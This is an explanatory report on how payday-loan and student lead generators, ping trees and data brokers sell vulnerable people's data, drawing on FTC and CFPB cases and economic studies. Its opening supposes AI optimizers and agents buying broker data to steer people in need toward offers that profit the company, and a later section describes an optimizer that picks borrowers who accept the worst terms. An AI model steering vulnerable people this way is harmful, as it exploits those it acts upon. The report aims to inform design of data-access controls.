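# How AI optimizers could use data brokers to find and steer vulnerable people, and how to limit it

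## How data about people in need is collected and sold

Companies in the United States buy and sell personal data about people who are short of money. A payday lender, which makes small, very high-interest loans due around the borrower's next payday, can buy the phone number and bank details of someone who asked for a loan seconds ago. An advertiser can pay to reach people marked in a database as old and poor, or as interested in diabetes. These people often do not know that the companies holding their data exist.

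Many people in need are vulnerable, meaning that lack of money, age, illness or urgent need makes them more likely than others to accept an offer that leaves them worse off. A company that knows this about someone can steer them by choosing what they see, when and in what words, so that they take the offer that makes the company money. An optimizer, which is software that keeps changing what it does to raise a measured result such as sales, can make these choices. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as databases, email and payments, so it could buy the data as well as act on it. How much either could do with a vulnerable person's data depends partly on data-access controls, the rules and technical barriers that decide who can obtain which personal data, and for what use. Designing these controls takes some knowledge of how the data moves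 between those who collect, sell and use it.

The two main products in this market are leads and segments. A lead is a record showing that a particular person is interested in a product, usually created when that person fills in a web form. Companies called lead generators collect and sell leads. A segment is a labelled group of people, which a company sells so that advertisers can reach everyone in it. People in a segment need not have asked for anything, because a data broker infers from other records who belongs there. A data broker is a company that sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Brokers also sell lists, which give the buyer people's names and contact details.

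### A loan application

*Led Astray* (2015), a report on online payday lending by the research group Upturn, follows a fictional borrower named Becky. She is 27, earns $25,000 a year as a receptionist at a Philadelphia clinic, and has just separated from her partner, whose income helped pay the rent. She types "need money to pay bills" into a search engine and clicks on an ad that promises fast cash.

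The ad leads to SpeedyLoans, a publisher (or "affiliate"), which is a website whose business is getting people to fill in forms. SpeedyLoans does not make loans itself. It owes the search engine $10 for Becky's click. Becky enters her name, email address and zip code, and on the next page her bank account numbers. SpeedyLoans sells the application for $75 to Lightning Leads, an aggregator, which collects leads from many publishers and prepares them for sale. Lightning Leads, whose name Becky never sees, runs an instant auction among lenders. LenderCo wins with a bid of $150, and Becky's browser takes her to LenderCo's site, where she agrees to the terms. She receives $500 the next day. She cannot repay it on time, so she pays repeated fees to postpone the due date, and after three months she has paid $1,200.

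These prices give companies like SpeedyLoans a reason to run whichever ad produces the most completed forms, whether or not the ad is accurate. SpeedyLoans pays $10 for every click and earns $75 only when someone completes a form, so it loses money unless more than about 13% of the people who click do. Jonathan Gillman's firm audits online marketing for banks, insurers and schools. At a workshop held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, he predicted that without clearer rules, "the aggressive ads will win" (FTC, *Follow the Lead* workshop transcript, 2015).

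LenderCo can afford to pay $150 for the lead because it collects $700 in interest and fees. A lender that charged much less could not match that bid. New York, for example, caps interest on short-term loans from non-banks at 16% a year, according to *Online Lead Generation* (2015), a guide by the consumer groups U.S. PIRG and CDD. At that rate, a three-month loan of $500 earns about $20, far less than the price of the lead. So an auction for people like Becky favors expensive loans even if no one in it behaves badly.

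Becky is invented, but the sums are realistic for the time. Upturn found that affiliates paid more than $10 a click to appear beside searches for "payday loans", and that leads sold for up to $200 at auction. After the loan, SpeedyLoans and Lightning Leads both keep selling Becky's details, at much lower prices, and she starts getting calls about new loans, debt relief and online classes.

### Inside the ping tree

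Payday lead generators sell loan applications through a ping tree, an automatic auction that offers each application to one buyer after another within seconds. The FTC staff paper *“Follow the Lead” Workshop* (2016) describes the general design, and Tim Madsen, who spoke at the workshop for an aggregator, explained it step by step.

The aggregator's software first checks the form for errors, such as a phone number with the wrong number of digits or an address that doesn't match the zip code, and for signs of fraud, such as hundreds of applications that share one bank account. Then it applies each lender's filters, which can cover the states where the lender operates, its opening hours and how many applications it can handle that day. The remaining lenders have already set the prices they will pay for an application. The software offers it to the lender with the highest price first, then moves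 down the list until one accepts. In Madsen's example, two lenders decline and the third accepts, and the applicant's browser is sent to the third lender's website. If every lender declines, the applicant sees a rejection page, and the application becomes a remnant lead, one that no lender in the ping tree bought. Aggregators have sold remnant leads to companies offering credit cards or debt relief, and in some cases to thieves.

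A payday loan application includes the applicant's employer, Social Security number and bank account, which lenders want so that they can decide on the spot. Each lender offered the application sees all of it before answering, so in Madsen's example three companies received the applicant's bank details and one of them paid. The FTC moderator asked whether an unscrupulous lender could decline an application and sell the data anyway. Madsen answered that "the potential is possibly there" and said that his company mixes fake applications in with the real ones to catch lenders who try. Lenders' access to data they don't buy matters more for designing controls than the prices do, because a rule that counts only completed sales will miss most of the companies that got the data.

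Data brokers can enter the chain before or after the auction. They verify leads by checking that the applicant lives at the address given, and they can "append" data the applicant never typed. Upturn describes services that take a name and address and add age, household income and education, and notes that credit bureaus can add something close to a credit score. Buyers can then filter on this data and bid only on, say, 40-year-olds in Georgia who earn less than $30,000.

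It is less clear how often this happens. Industry speakers told the FTC staff that lead companies mostly use brokers to verify leads, and the staff could not establish how much they also use them to supplement leads. Glenn McKay, a lead generation executive at the workshop, said that lead generators do not score people. Pam Dixon, a privacy researcher, replied that the scoring happens before the lead reaches them, so they could both be right. U.S. PIRG and CDD quote an industry guide that recommends appending data in real time to rank leads by how likely they are to buy, which shows that the product exists.

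Speakers at the same workshop disagreed about how often leads are resold. Paul McConville of LeadiD, a company that tracks leads with a code on the web form, said that sellers now sold most mortgage leads once and education leads twice, down from three to five times a few years before. Dixon said her research had found no such drop. By McConville's estimate, his figures covered nearly all mortgage and education leads, but they came only from sites that had installed his company's code. Gillman pointed out that a site posing as a government office is unlikely to install it. McConville gave no figures for payday loans.

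Old leads keep some value. Aaron Rieke, speaking for Upturn, said that payday leads end up as marketing lists, and that anyone could go online and buy a list of Spanish speakers who had looked for a payday loan six months earlier. Others can then use a person's own loan request to find them.

### A segment on its way to an ad

Brokers build most segments from sources less directly tied to a person's request, such as property and voter registers, court filings, warranty cards, loyalty schemes and code inside mobile apps. They also buy a great deal of data from one another. The FTC's *Data Brokers* (2014) studied nine brokers and found that seven supplied data to each other and one held 3,000 segments for nearly every US consumer. Brokers sell both facts, such as an address or age, and inferences. For example, they may infer that somebody with a boating license probably likes boats, and they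 use the same reasoning to sort people by low income, age or illness.

An online advertiser needs to recognize a phone or a browser, so it can't use a list of names and postal addresses alone. The broker therefore matches its file to other identifiers. *Explaining data broker* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual ones: a phone's advertising ID, the ID of an internet-connected television, a household guessed from its internet address, or a "hashed" email. Hashing turns an email address into a fixed string of characters. Two companies that hash the same address get the same string, so they can match their files without sharing the address itself.

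The segment then goes on sale in the software advertisers use to buy ads. When a person opens a web page or an app, an ad exchange offers the empty space to bidders in a bid request, which can include the segments the person belongs to. Under OpenRTB, the technical standard for these auctions, each provider's data has its own slot in the request. AppMonet's *OpenRtbEcto.V2.BidRequest.Data*, a page of developer documentation, notes that one request can mix data from several providers. A bidder looking for people short of cash can therefore combine one broker's estimate of income with another's record of recent behavior, bid, and, if it wins, show the person its ad without knowing their name. If the ad leads to a loan form and the person fills it in, the bidder has a lead that includes their name and bank account.

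Price limits the use of this data less than it used to. The Trade Desk, which runs one of the larger buying platforms, told customers that those who bought outside data had been spending close to 20% of their media costs on it. In September 2025, as Rijo reports, it replaced separate quotes for each segment with a charge of 3.3% or 4.4% of the cost of the ad in one mode, and no extra charge in another. Under the old pricing, an advertiser had to decide whether each segment was worth its cost. In the second mode, adding a segment costs nothing extra, so there is no financial reason for an optimizer to leave one untried.

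### Credit reports and marketing files

US law regulates some of this data strictly but most of it lightly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers data that companies supply for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance, housing and similar matters. A credit bureau may release a person's report only for a use the act allows, called a permissible purpose. According to the FTC's study of brokers, the act "generally does not cover" sales for marketing. The general ban on unfair and deceptive practices still applies to marketing files, and some states, especially California, have added their own requirements.

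Whether the act applies depends much more on what the buyer does with the data than on what the data reveals. Suppose a broker estimates that Becky is poor. The act applies if the broker sells that estimate to a lender deciding whether to approve her. It generally does not apply if the buyer is an advertiser deciding whether to show her a payday loan or a bank's credit card, even though that decision may cost her more. Dixon told the FTC workshop that companies can average the credit data of four to seven neighboring homes and use the result as a stand-in for each resident's score. She said no regulation stopped anyone from applying such scores to people in the market for a loan.

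U.S. PIRG and CDD argue that targeting this precise amounts to screening people for credit, and that the act's protections should apply. Brokers answer that the act does not cover them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, addressed the question in a proposed rule that would have limited data sales for purposes such as marketing, according to *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick. American Banker's *CFPB kills proposal to rein in data brokers* quotes an opponent who said the bureau was trying to rewrite the statute, which only Congress can do. It also explains a practical worry about "credit header" data, the name, address and Social Security number at the top of a credit report, which many companies use to verify identity and stop fraud. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025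 in *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), leaving the act's coverage roughly as Congress set it in 1970. Its reasons included doubts that commenters had raised about the bureau's legal authority.

### What the trade offers in return

Defenders of the trade say it helps borrowers too, because lead generators find customers more cheaply than many lenders could, and a borrower who fills in one form may hear from several lenders. The second benefit depends on the auction's design. A representative of LendingTree, a loan marketplace, told the workshop that it shows an applicant up to five lenders side by side. A ping tree produces one offer, from the willing lender that named the highest price for the lead. The FTC staff warned that people may not realize their details sometimes go to the company that pays most rather than the one that suits them best.

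Brokers have a better case on fraud prevention. The FTC credited them with helping to stop impostors, and with letting small businesses reach customers they could not otherwise find. But identity checks and marketing lists are separate products, and only four of the nine brokers the FTC studied sold tools for checking identity and detecting fraud. A limit on marketing sales need not end identity checks, as long as its drafters account for data that both products use, such as credit headers.

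The claim that selling applicants' data makes loans cheaper rests on a study of mortgages. *Screening incentives and privacy protection in financial markets* (Kim and Wagman, 2015) begins with a mathematical model in which a lender posts a price, gathers records about each applicant, rejects those who look risky, and may sell the records to another firm, such as an insurer. Because it can sell the records, the lender gathers more of them. It then finds reasons to reject more applicants, and those it accepts pay less.

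Kim and Wagman then studied five counties around San Francisco. Three had adopted rules requiring lenders to get a customer's consent before selling the data. Wagman treated this as close to a ban, because hardly anyone changes a default setting. Refusals fell in those three counties, and more foreclosures began there in 2007 and 2008. Wagman told the workshop that where lenders could sell the data freely, a refusal rate of 20% might become 21%. This increase in refusals was larger in neighborhoods with more minority residents.

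Jessica Rich, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told the workshop that according to this study borrowers "received lower cost mortgages", and the staff paper repeated the point. That overstates the evidence. The lower prices come from the study's model, while the measured results in the study's abstract are refusals and foreclosures, which fit the model but don't show that anyone's mortgage got cheaper. *The Tradeoffs of Consumer Privacy Protection*, a summary from Wagman's own university, Illinois Tech, presents the price effect as part of a "possible explanation" for those results.

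Later work did measure prices, with mixed results. Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) studied California's privacy act of 2020 and found that online lenders offered lower rates after it took effect, especially to groups that banks had served poorly. They compared online lenders with banks in counties on either side of the state border. Relative to banks, applications to online lenders rose by about 14% and their mortgage rates fell by about 0.08 percentage points, according to the slides of Sanchez del Villar (2023), in *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*. Doerr and colleagues think the act eased people's worries about giving data to online lenders. These figures compare two kinds of lender, so they don't show whether Californians as a whole paid less. Another comparison across the border, limited to lenders that worked on both sides, found that the act raised mortgage rates in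 California by about 0.05 percentage points. Both findings can be true, because online lenders' rates can fall relative to banks' rates while overall rates rise.

None of this work covered payday loans, and there is reason to doubt that the benefit in Kim and Wagman's model would carry over to them. That benefit comes from turning away people who are likely to default, which a mortgage lender wants to do because it loses money on defaults. Upturn reports that most payday borrowers renew so often that they pay more in fees than they borrowed. LenderCo profited from Becky because she could not repay on time and kept paying anyway, so better data about her finances would have given it little reason to turn her down.

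## Tracing payday loan applications to their buyers

Between 2013 and 2022, US regulators sued several companies that sold or misused payday loan applications, and the court papers show where many of the applications went. In the three cases for which the FTC published figures, lenders bought at most 16% of the applications. Some of the rest went to a company that took money directly from applicants' bank accounts.

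Applicants can be harmed in different ways, and a control that stops one may not stop another. A buyer can steal from them. A ping tree can send them to a lender that charges more than they needed to pay. Some will take a loan that leaves them worse off even at the lowest price available. The FTC has proved in court that buyers have stolen from applicants. The evidence on overpriced loans is mostly allegation, and economists disagree about whether payday loans harm the people who take them.

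### Ideal Financial and its suppliers

Ideal Financial Solutions, a publicly traded company with offices in Utah, bought payday loan applications, often ones that lenders had rejected. It then charged the applicants about $30 each for financial products they never ordered. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada made these findings in its *Order Granting in Part Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015), so they are not just a regulator's allegations.

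Ideal loaded the applications into a database, split them into batches and assigned each batch to a shell company. It then told a payment processor to charge every account in the batch. Between January 2009 and January 2013, Ideal tried to take tens of millions of dollars from more than a million people. Its finance chief described the business in an email as "Using crappy data to charge people for a service they do not want." When people phoned to complain, Ideal's agents said they had agreed to the charge while applying for a loan, but the agents could not say on which website. In some campaigns, banks and customers reversed more than half of the charges.

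Payment processors had shut more than 20 of Ideal's accounts by May 2010, over two years before the FTC sued. The processors had good evidence that something was wrong, but Ideal opened new accounts in the names of new shell companies.

The court's final order, *Federal Trade Commission v. Ideal Financial Solutions, Inc. et al* (2016), put people's losses at $43,083,720 after refunds. The FTC argued that Ideal's leaders had posed as a lender to buy declined applications. If so, a seller could not have detected the deception just by asking its buyers whether they were lenders.

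The FTC sued Ideal in January 2013, according to Courthouse News, and then pursued the companies that had supplied it, including LeapLab, an Arizona data broker. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014), LeapLab gathered hundreds of thousands of applications from thousands of payday loan websites and from other brokers. LeapLab's chairman, John Ayers, testified in the Ideal case that LeapLab did not know most of these websites, and that applicants could not have authorized Ideal's charges because the sites did not mention Ideal's products.

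LeapLab began selling to Ideal around February 2012. The FTC alleged that in April, LeapLab's chief executive confronted Ayers about the unauthorized charges and resigned less than two weeks later. Ayers then hired Ideal's vice president of marketing, who had built 85 websites to persuade payment processors that Ideal had real customers. Only eight people had ever bought anything from those sites. The former vice president told LeapLab's chief operating officer how Ideal made its money, and LeapLab kept selling to Ideal until October. Ideal took at least $4.12 million using LeapLab's data alone.

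Sequoia One, a Florida company, bought applications and collected them on its own websites. The FTC alleged in 2015 that it sold Ideal the account details of more than 500,000 people, often for about 50 cents each, when lenders sometimes paid $100 or more. Ideal took at least $7.1 million from them. At 50 cents each, Sequoia One would have earned about $250,000 from the sales, or about $1 for every $28 the applicants lost.

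An Ideal executive told Sequoia One's owner in 2011 that Ideal was charging people a "blind bump", a fee hidden in a website's terms, according to the complaint as reported by Courthouse News. After banks started asking about the withdrawals, Sequoia One and a sister company set up websites under another name as a front.

The CFPB (2014) accused the Hydra Group, a network of related companies, of buying people's financial details and depositing $200 or $300 in their accounts without asking. It said the group then treated the deposits as payday loans and repeatedly withdrew "finance charges", in some cases totaling thousands of dollars. The FTC sued a second group over the same scheme. Much of the data apparently came from lead generation websites, according to PIRG's *CFPB, FTC Take Separate Actions Against Two Illegal Online Payday “Cash-Grab” Schemes*.

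### What the leftover applications were worth

LeapLab's prices give a rough idea of how much a seller depended on non-lenders like Ideal. The FTC alleged that LeapLab sold about 5% of its applications to online lenders, for $10 to $150 each, and the other 95% to non-lenders, for about $0.50 each. On those figures, lenders paid $50 to $750 for every 100 applications LeapLab sold and non-lenders paid about $47.50, so non-lenders supplied 6% to 49% of the revenue.

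The true share was probably higher than this estimate, because LeapLab often sold the same application to several non-lenders. If it sold each application to two non-lenders, the $47.50 becomes $95 and the range becomes 11% to 66%.

If lenders usually paid LeapLab close to $150 per application, it could have stopped selling to non-lenders and lost little income. If they usually paid $10, it would have lost half its income or more, and a ban on such sales would have threatened the whole business. Either way, LeapLab already had the applications, so nearly all the money it made by selling them to non-lenders for 50 cents each was profit.

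The price did even less to deter the thief. One successful $30 charge paid for 60 applications. If the price had risen tenfold, to $5, Ideal would still have covered its data costs if one charge in six went through, and it exceeded that rate even in campaigns where half the charges bounced. Raising the price of data would therefore be a poor way to keep it from thieves.

### Blue Global and ITMedia

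Blue Global, also in Arizona, ran at least 38 websites and collected more than 15 million loan applications. It promised to search a network of 100 or more lenders for the one with the best terms. The FTC alleged in 2017 that Blue Global instead sold each application to the first buyer willing to pay, regardless of how that buyer planned to use it. The company asked applicants for information including driver's license numbers, military history, past bankruptcies and an approximate credit score, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Some Online Loan Applications Endanger Consumers*.

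Blue Global ran several ping trees at once and showed the full, unmasked application to each bidder in turn. The FTC said that the company did not check whether buyers were lenders and often sold to firms that gave no business address. Blue Global ignored applicants' complaints that "phantom" debt collectors, who demand payment of debts that don't exist, were using their details.

The FTC announced that 98% of the applications in this case "were sold or distributed to non-lenders", but some news reports shortened this to "sold". The law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles With Lead Generation Firm For Illegally Selling Consumer Data* reports that, according to the complaint, Blue Global sold 26% to non-lenders and less than 2% to lenders. It distributed the other 72% or so without selling them, presumably by showing them to bidders who turned them down, so a record of completed sales would miss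 them.

These figures also imply that non-lenders paid roughly $44 million or more, over 40% of the company's revenue from leads. The FTC put that revenue at more than $104 million. Lenders bought about 300,000 applications at most, which would have come to $60 million even at the top price of $200 each. Non-lenders therefore paid an average of at least $11 or so per application, compared with LeapLab's 50 cents.

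Buyers who weren't lenders may have paid $11 partly because the applications were fresh, since Blue Global offered them within seconds, and partly because some of these buyers were middlemen for lenders. T3Leads, a California aggregator, sold to "data managers", which buy leads on behalf of lenders, and to brokers with their own buyer networks, according to the CFPB's *Complaint for Violations of the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010* (2016). T3 did not know who the final buyers were. So an application sold to a non-lender may still reach a lender, and percentages like these don't measure how many applicants got a loan offer.

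The same caution applies to ITMedia, which ran at least 200 websites with names like badcreditloans.com. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Relief* (2022), ITMedia told applicants that it would share their details only with "trusted" or "qualified" lenders. But the FTC alleged that 84% of the applications it collected from January 2016 on went to marketers, sellers of debt relief and credit repair, and companies that would resell them. ITMedia often did not know why a buyer wanted the data, or at times even where the buyer was. Some of its buyers were lenders that the FTC had sued in 2021 for overcharging payday borrowers by tens of millions of dollars.

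ITMedia also traded through twelve other companies, with registered addresses in Nevada and Utah, whose owners let it do business in their names. Anyone trying to trace an application would first have had to find out that these sellers were all the same business.

The FTC also charged ITMedia with violating the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a charge it had not brought against LeapLab. It alleged that ITMedia obtained applicants' credit scores and passed them on to help market leads, which is not a permissible purpose under the Act. ITMedia settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Settles with Loan Application Company Over Alleged Misuse*.

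### What the orders cost the sellers

Most of the judgments were large, but three of the six groups of defendants below had to pay little or nothing.

| Defendants | Judgment | Amount due under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Financial, its subsidiaries and four individuals (2016) | $43.1 million | $43.1 million |
| Sitesearch, formerly LeapLab Corporation (2015) | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
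| John Ayers and two related companies (2016) | $5.7 million | Nothing, because they could not pay |
| Sequoia One's owner and three associates (2015 and 2016) | $3.7 million to $7.1 million each, some of it joint | $60,000 between them |
| Blue Global and its chief executive (2017) | $104 million | Nothing, because they could not pay |
| ITMedia and its owners and officers (2022) | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

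Defendants do not always pay what they owe. Sitesearch never answered the lawsuit. Blue Global and its chief executive filed for bankruptcy, according to VentureBeat's *FTC shuts down Blue Global for sharing consumers loan application data*. In the Sequoia One case, the FTC (2016) said the owner's $45,000 was virtually everything he had. The $60,000 that he and his associates owed was less than 1% of what Ideal took using their data.

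In the LeapLab case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Final Judgment and Order for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2015) based the sum owed on what applicants had lost rather than what the company had earned. Under this approach, a seller that charges 50 cents an application can owe far more than it earned, but this matters less if it has no money left by the time of the judgment.

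The FTC has since lost the power it used to win most of these sums. It brought the earlier cases under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, that this section does not authorize courts to award money. The credit reporting act still provides for civil penalties, such as the $1.5 million from ITMedia. The FTC would find it harder to win money from a company that sells the same applications without handling credit scores.

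The orders' other terms may matter more than the sums. The FTC announced that the settlements with Ayers and his companies banned them from selling sensitive personal data and gave them 30 days to destroy what they held. The court barred Ideal and the people behind it from collecting or disclosing account numbers, except for transactions the customer had expressly authorized (FTC, 2016). Blue Global had to verify its buyers' identities and get applicants' express consent. But these terms bind only the defendants, and most came after the data had already changed hands.

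### Steering applicants to expensive lenders

The CFPB's cases concern applications that did reach a lender. In its complaint against Dmitry Fomichev, a co-founder of T3Leads, the bureau alleged that T3's ping tree steered people to more expensive loans than they might otherwise have gotten.

Many of T3's lenders were based abroad or organized by Native American tribes, and typically claimed that state lending laws did not apply to them. They generally charged higher interest than lenders that followed state law, so they could bid more for applications and ended up at the top of the tree. Yet some of the websites that sent applications to T3 told people they would get the best rates or the most suitable lender.

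T3 did not tell the websites which lenders bought the applications, or tell the lenders which websites the applications came from. This let the websites say they didn't know the terms of the loans, and let the lenders say they didn't know what the websites had promised. In 2013 T3 asked its buyers whether they complied with the laws of the states where they lent. Many did not reply, but T3 kept selling to them.

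Lenders also told T3 which applications had turned into loans, and T3 used this to adjust its system so that more of them would. This simple optimizer raised the number of loans, but neither T3 nor its lenders gave it data on what the loans cost borrowers. It could therefore select people who would accept the worst terms without anyone deciding to look for them.

The argument is plausible, but the complaint includes few figures to support it. The CFPB did not compare lenders' interest rates or estimate how many applicants would have qualified for a cheaper loan. Upturn found that lead generators also target people in states that ban payday lending, so some applicants had no lawful payday loan to compare with.

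For those people, a simpler question is whether the loan was legal. In 2017 the CFPB alleged that Zero Parallel, an aggregator founded by T3's other co-founder, had sold applications to lenders whose loans were void in the applicants' states. Zero Parallel agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty. Before selling an application, an aggregator can check whether the loan would be legal far more easily than it can find the best available loan, because it already knows where the applicant lives and which lender is bidding.

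### Whether payday loans harm borrowers

No regulator in these cases had to prove that payday loans harm borrowers. Economists have studied whether they do, and the best-known studies have conflicting results.

In *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, Brian Melzer (2011) studied families in states that banned payday loans. Melzer compared those living within 25 miles of a state that allowed the loans, who could drive there to borrow, with those living farther away. Among families earning $15,000 to $50,000 a year, access to the loans raised the share who had trouble paying bills by about 25%. Melzer found no sign that the loans relieved hardship.

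Adair Morse's *Payday Lenders: Heroes or Villains?* (2011) found that payday lenders reduced foreclosures after natural disasters in California. Morse compared neighborhoods that had payday lenders with similar ones that did not, using places without a disaster to account for other differences. Foreclosures rose by 4.5 per 1,000 homes in the year after a disaster, and payday lenders prevented 1.0 to 1.3 of those. The lenders made no difference when homeowners' insurance covered the disaster, which is consistent with the loans covering a sudden shortage of cash.

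These results are compatible because a loan can save someone's home after a flood and still make an ordinary month harder for a family that is always a little short of money. Both studies measured what happened to everyone in places where the loans were available, rather than following individual borrowers.

For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott and co-authors asked customers of a large payday lender in Indiana how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. The average answer was 70%, and 74% of those in the control group did. Only the least experienced quarter of borrowers clearly underestimated their chance of borrowing again. Critics of payday lending often argue that borrowers wrongly expect to repay quickly, and experts surveyed before the study expected much more overoptimism than it found.

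Heavy repeat borrowing, of the kind Upturn reported, therefore doesn't by itself show either that most borrowers misjudged the loan or that they were content. The researchers offered some customers $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for the eight weeks. Customers valued this offer more than people who were happy with their own future choices would, which implies that they expected to borrow more than they wanted to. In the researchers' model, a ban on payday loans leaves borrowers worse off, while a limit on repeat loans might help them.

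We can't infer much from these three studies about Becky, the receptionist whose application LenderCo bought, because they all concern loans from shops, not from whichever online lender outbid the others. If this was her first payday loan, she also belongs to the group that Allcott and colleagues found most likely to misjudge how long the debt would last. Their average result offers little reassurance about a system that can pick out such people.

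Unlike controls against theft and steering, a control meant to keep people from being offered payday loans at all depends on how this dispute ends, and the evidence for such a control is mixed.

### The tests regulators applied

In the LeapLab case, the FTC asked whether buyers had a legitimate need for applicants' Social Security and bank account numbers. A company selling debt advice might use an applicant's phone number, but it doesn't need their bank account number. The FTC therefore objected to LeapLab's sales to telemarketers as well as to Ideal, although it did not accuse the telemarketers of theft. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Applicants could hardly avoid the sales because they didn't know about them.

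The legitimate need test has two weaknesses. No court examined it in a contested trial in the LeapLab case, because one defendant defaulted and the others settled. Any genuine lender also passes the test, however expensive its loans. For example, the lenders at the top of T3's ping tree needed bank account numbers as much as any other lender.

Regulators also looked at what the seller knew. LeapLab and Sequoia One were easy cases because they kept selling after people had told them about the unauthorized charges. Blue Global and T3 had been careless rather than complicit, and regulators objected that the companies had not checked their buyers. Without that requirement, sellers could escape liability by not knowing what their buyers did, which would give them a good reason not to check.

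Knowledge still matters when a regulator wants an individual to pay. In the Ideal case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada required proof that the person took part in the conduct or had authority over it, and that the person knew the truth, was recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided it. The court held one manager, who said it "wasn't [his] job" to think about why customers complained, liable for $36.6 million.

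The third test was whether the seller had told applicants the truth. Blue Global had promised the best terms and then ignored loan terms when it chose a buyer. ITMedia had promised trusted lenders and sold to marketers. This test is the easiest to apply, because a regulator can compare the website with the sales records, but it is also the easiest to evade, because a seller can promise less. If Blue Global had told applicants plainly that it would sell their details to the first company willing to pay, it would not have deceived anyone who read the notice, and the same buyers could still have ended up with the same bank account numbers.

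## Tracing student leads to for-profit colleges

For-profit colleges bought leads for much the same reason that payday lenders did. Regulators sued LeapLab and Blue Global over what their buyers did with people's details, but in the education cases the lead generators themselves did most of the deceiving, often by posing as military recruiters or employers. The FTC later pursued one of their buyers, Career Education Corporation, which paid $30 million to settle in 2019.

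Most of these cases settled, so no court tested the FTC's allegations in them. The exception was the lead generator EduTrek, which contested its case and lost.

### What a new student was worth

Students can spend federal grants and loans at for-profit colleges, and the colleges keep the tuition even if the student never earns enough to repay the loan. When a borrower defaults, taxpayers bear nearly all the loss, and the government can seize the borrower's tax refunds and part of their wages. The colleges took in about $24 billion of this aid in the 2008–09 school year, according to *For-Profit Colleges* (Kutz, 2010), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The GAO reported almost $32 billion for the following school year.

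Leads cost little compared with tuition. A bachelor's degree at Career Education's colleges cost between $54,360 and $60,450, while the highest price for a lead in the FTC's cases was $125. A new student who dropped out after paying for a tenth of the cheaper degree, about $5,400, would still have covered the cost of 43 leads at that price. The college also had to pay teachers and recruiters, but the price of leads alone gave it little reason to be selective about which ones it bought.

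Enrolling a veteran could bring a for-profit college more revenue than the veteran's own tuition. These colleges had to get at least 10% of their revenue from sources other than federal student aid, and some were at or near the limit. Veterans' education benefits counted toward the 10% even though they are also federal money, so each dollar of benefits let a college at the limit take up to nine more dollars in student aid. This made veterans and service members "prime targets" for recruiters, according to *Harkin Report Reveals Troubling Realities of For-Profit Schools*, a summary of a two-year inquiry by the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Congress closed this loophole in 2021.

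The FTC alleged that Career Education's telemarketers had to meet a monthly enrollment quota or face dismissal. An enrollment counted only if the student stayed past the period for canceling without penalty. This rule could have discouraged telemarketers from enrolling people who didn't want to attend, but they instead called new students up to six times a day during that period to stop them from canceling.

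### How lead generators got people's details

Sunkey Publishing and Fanmail.com, both in Alabama, ran imitation military recruitment sites from at least 2010. Someone who searched for "US Army" might see an ad that led to armyenlist.com, where photos of uniformed service members surrounded a form headed "U.S. Army Information Request". According to the FTC, a second form asked for more details beneath a promise that the person's information "will not be shared with anyone else". Tens of thousands of people visited the sites each month, according to Federal Times' *Feds shut down alleged copycat military recruiting sites* (2018).

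The steering toward college began on the website. In his statement on the case, *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra, Joined by Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra (2018) described an imagined 17-year-old's visit to army.com. She submits her details and sees the heading "We Salute You!", but then reads that the military is downsizing and that college graduates can serve their country in other ways. According to the advocacy group Veterans Education Success (2020), the Army was actually short of recruits.

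A telemarketer then phoned. The training materials told callers to stress the name of the service and pause, as in "Hello, this is NAVY… Enlist calling for John", so that fewer people would hang up. The caller checked the person's details, said that the military supports earning a degree, and offered information about "military friendly" colleges. If the person agreed, the caller described one or two colleges that paid for leads, and Sunkey sold the person's details for $15 to $40. The Defense Department requires its own marketing contractors to send recruits' details through a central clearinghouse, but Sunkey sent the details it collected to its call centers or to colleges.

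Expand, a Florida company, gathered job openings from around the internet and posted summaries on its site, Gigats.com, often with the employer's real logo. According to the FTC, people who filled in what looked like an application then had to phone for an "interview". Some reached an employee. Others heard SaleMaker, a program that played a recorded script while an employee listened and picked a recorded reply to each question. Callers heard the false claim that employers paid Gigats to screen applicants, and the questions soon moved from work to education.

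The applicant then spoke to an "independent" education advisor, who recommended only colleges that paid Expand. The advisor either transferred the call to a college or sent the applicant's details to several, and Expand earned $22 to $125 for each lead that met a college's requirements. Expand never passed the job application to the employer, but it did email applicants a link to the employer's real application page, where some found that the job was gone or had never existed.

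EduTrek, which later traded as Day Pacer, bought its data from other companies' websites. One advertised "Thousands of Government Jobs" above the seals of federal agencies. Others offered help with unemployment benefits or with Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so many people who filled in the forms revealed that they were poor or out of work. EduTrek's staff called them about college instead. The company trained its staff to press on when people objected, and gave prizes to employees who finished the pitch anyway.

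The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) that EduTrek made at least 3.67 million calls to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry, the federal list of people who have asked not to get sales calls. EduTrek's partner firms, many of them abroad, made about 40 million more.

QuinStreet ran GIBill.com, a site named after the law that pays for veterans' education, and gave visitors the false impression that the military recommended certain colleges. The company settled with 30 state attorneys general in 2012, and the Department of Veterans Affairs took over the site.

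Many of the people behind these leads wanted a job, a benefit or a place in the Navy, and had no interest in college until a telemarketer brought it up. A college that checked only whether the person had said yes on the phone would have found nothing wrong.

### The buyer

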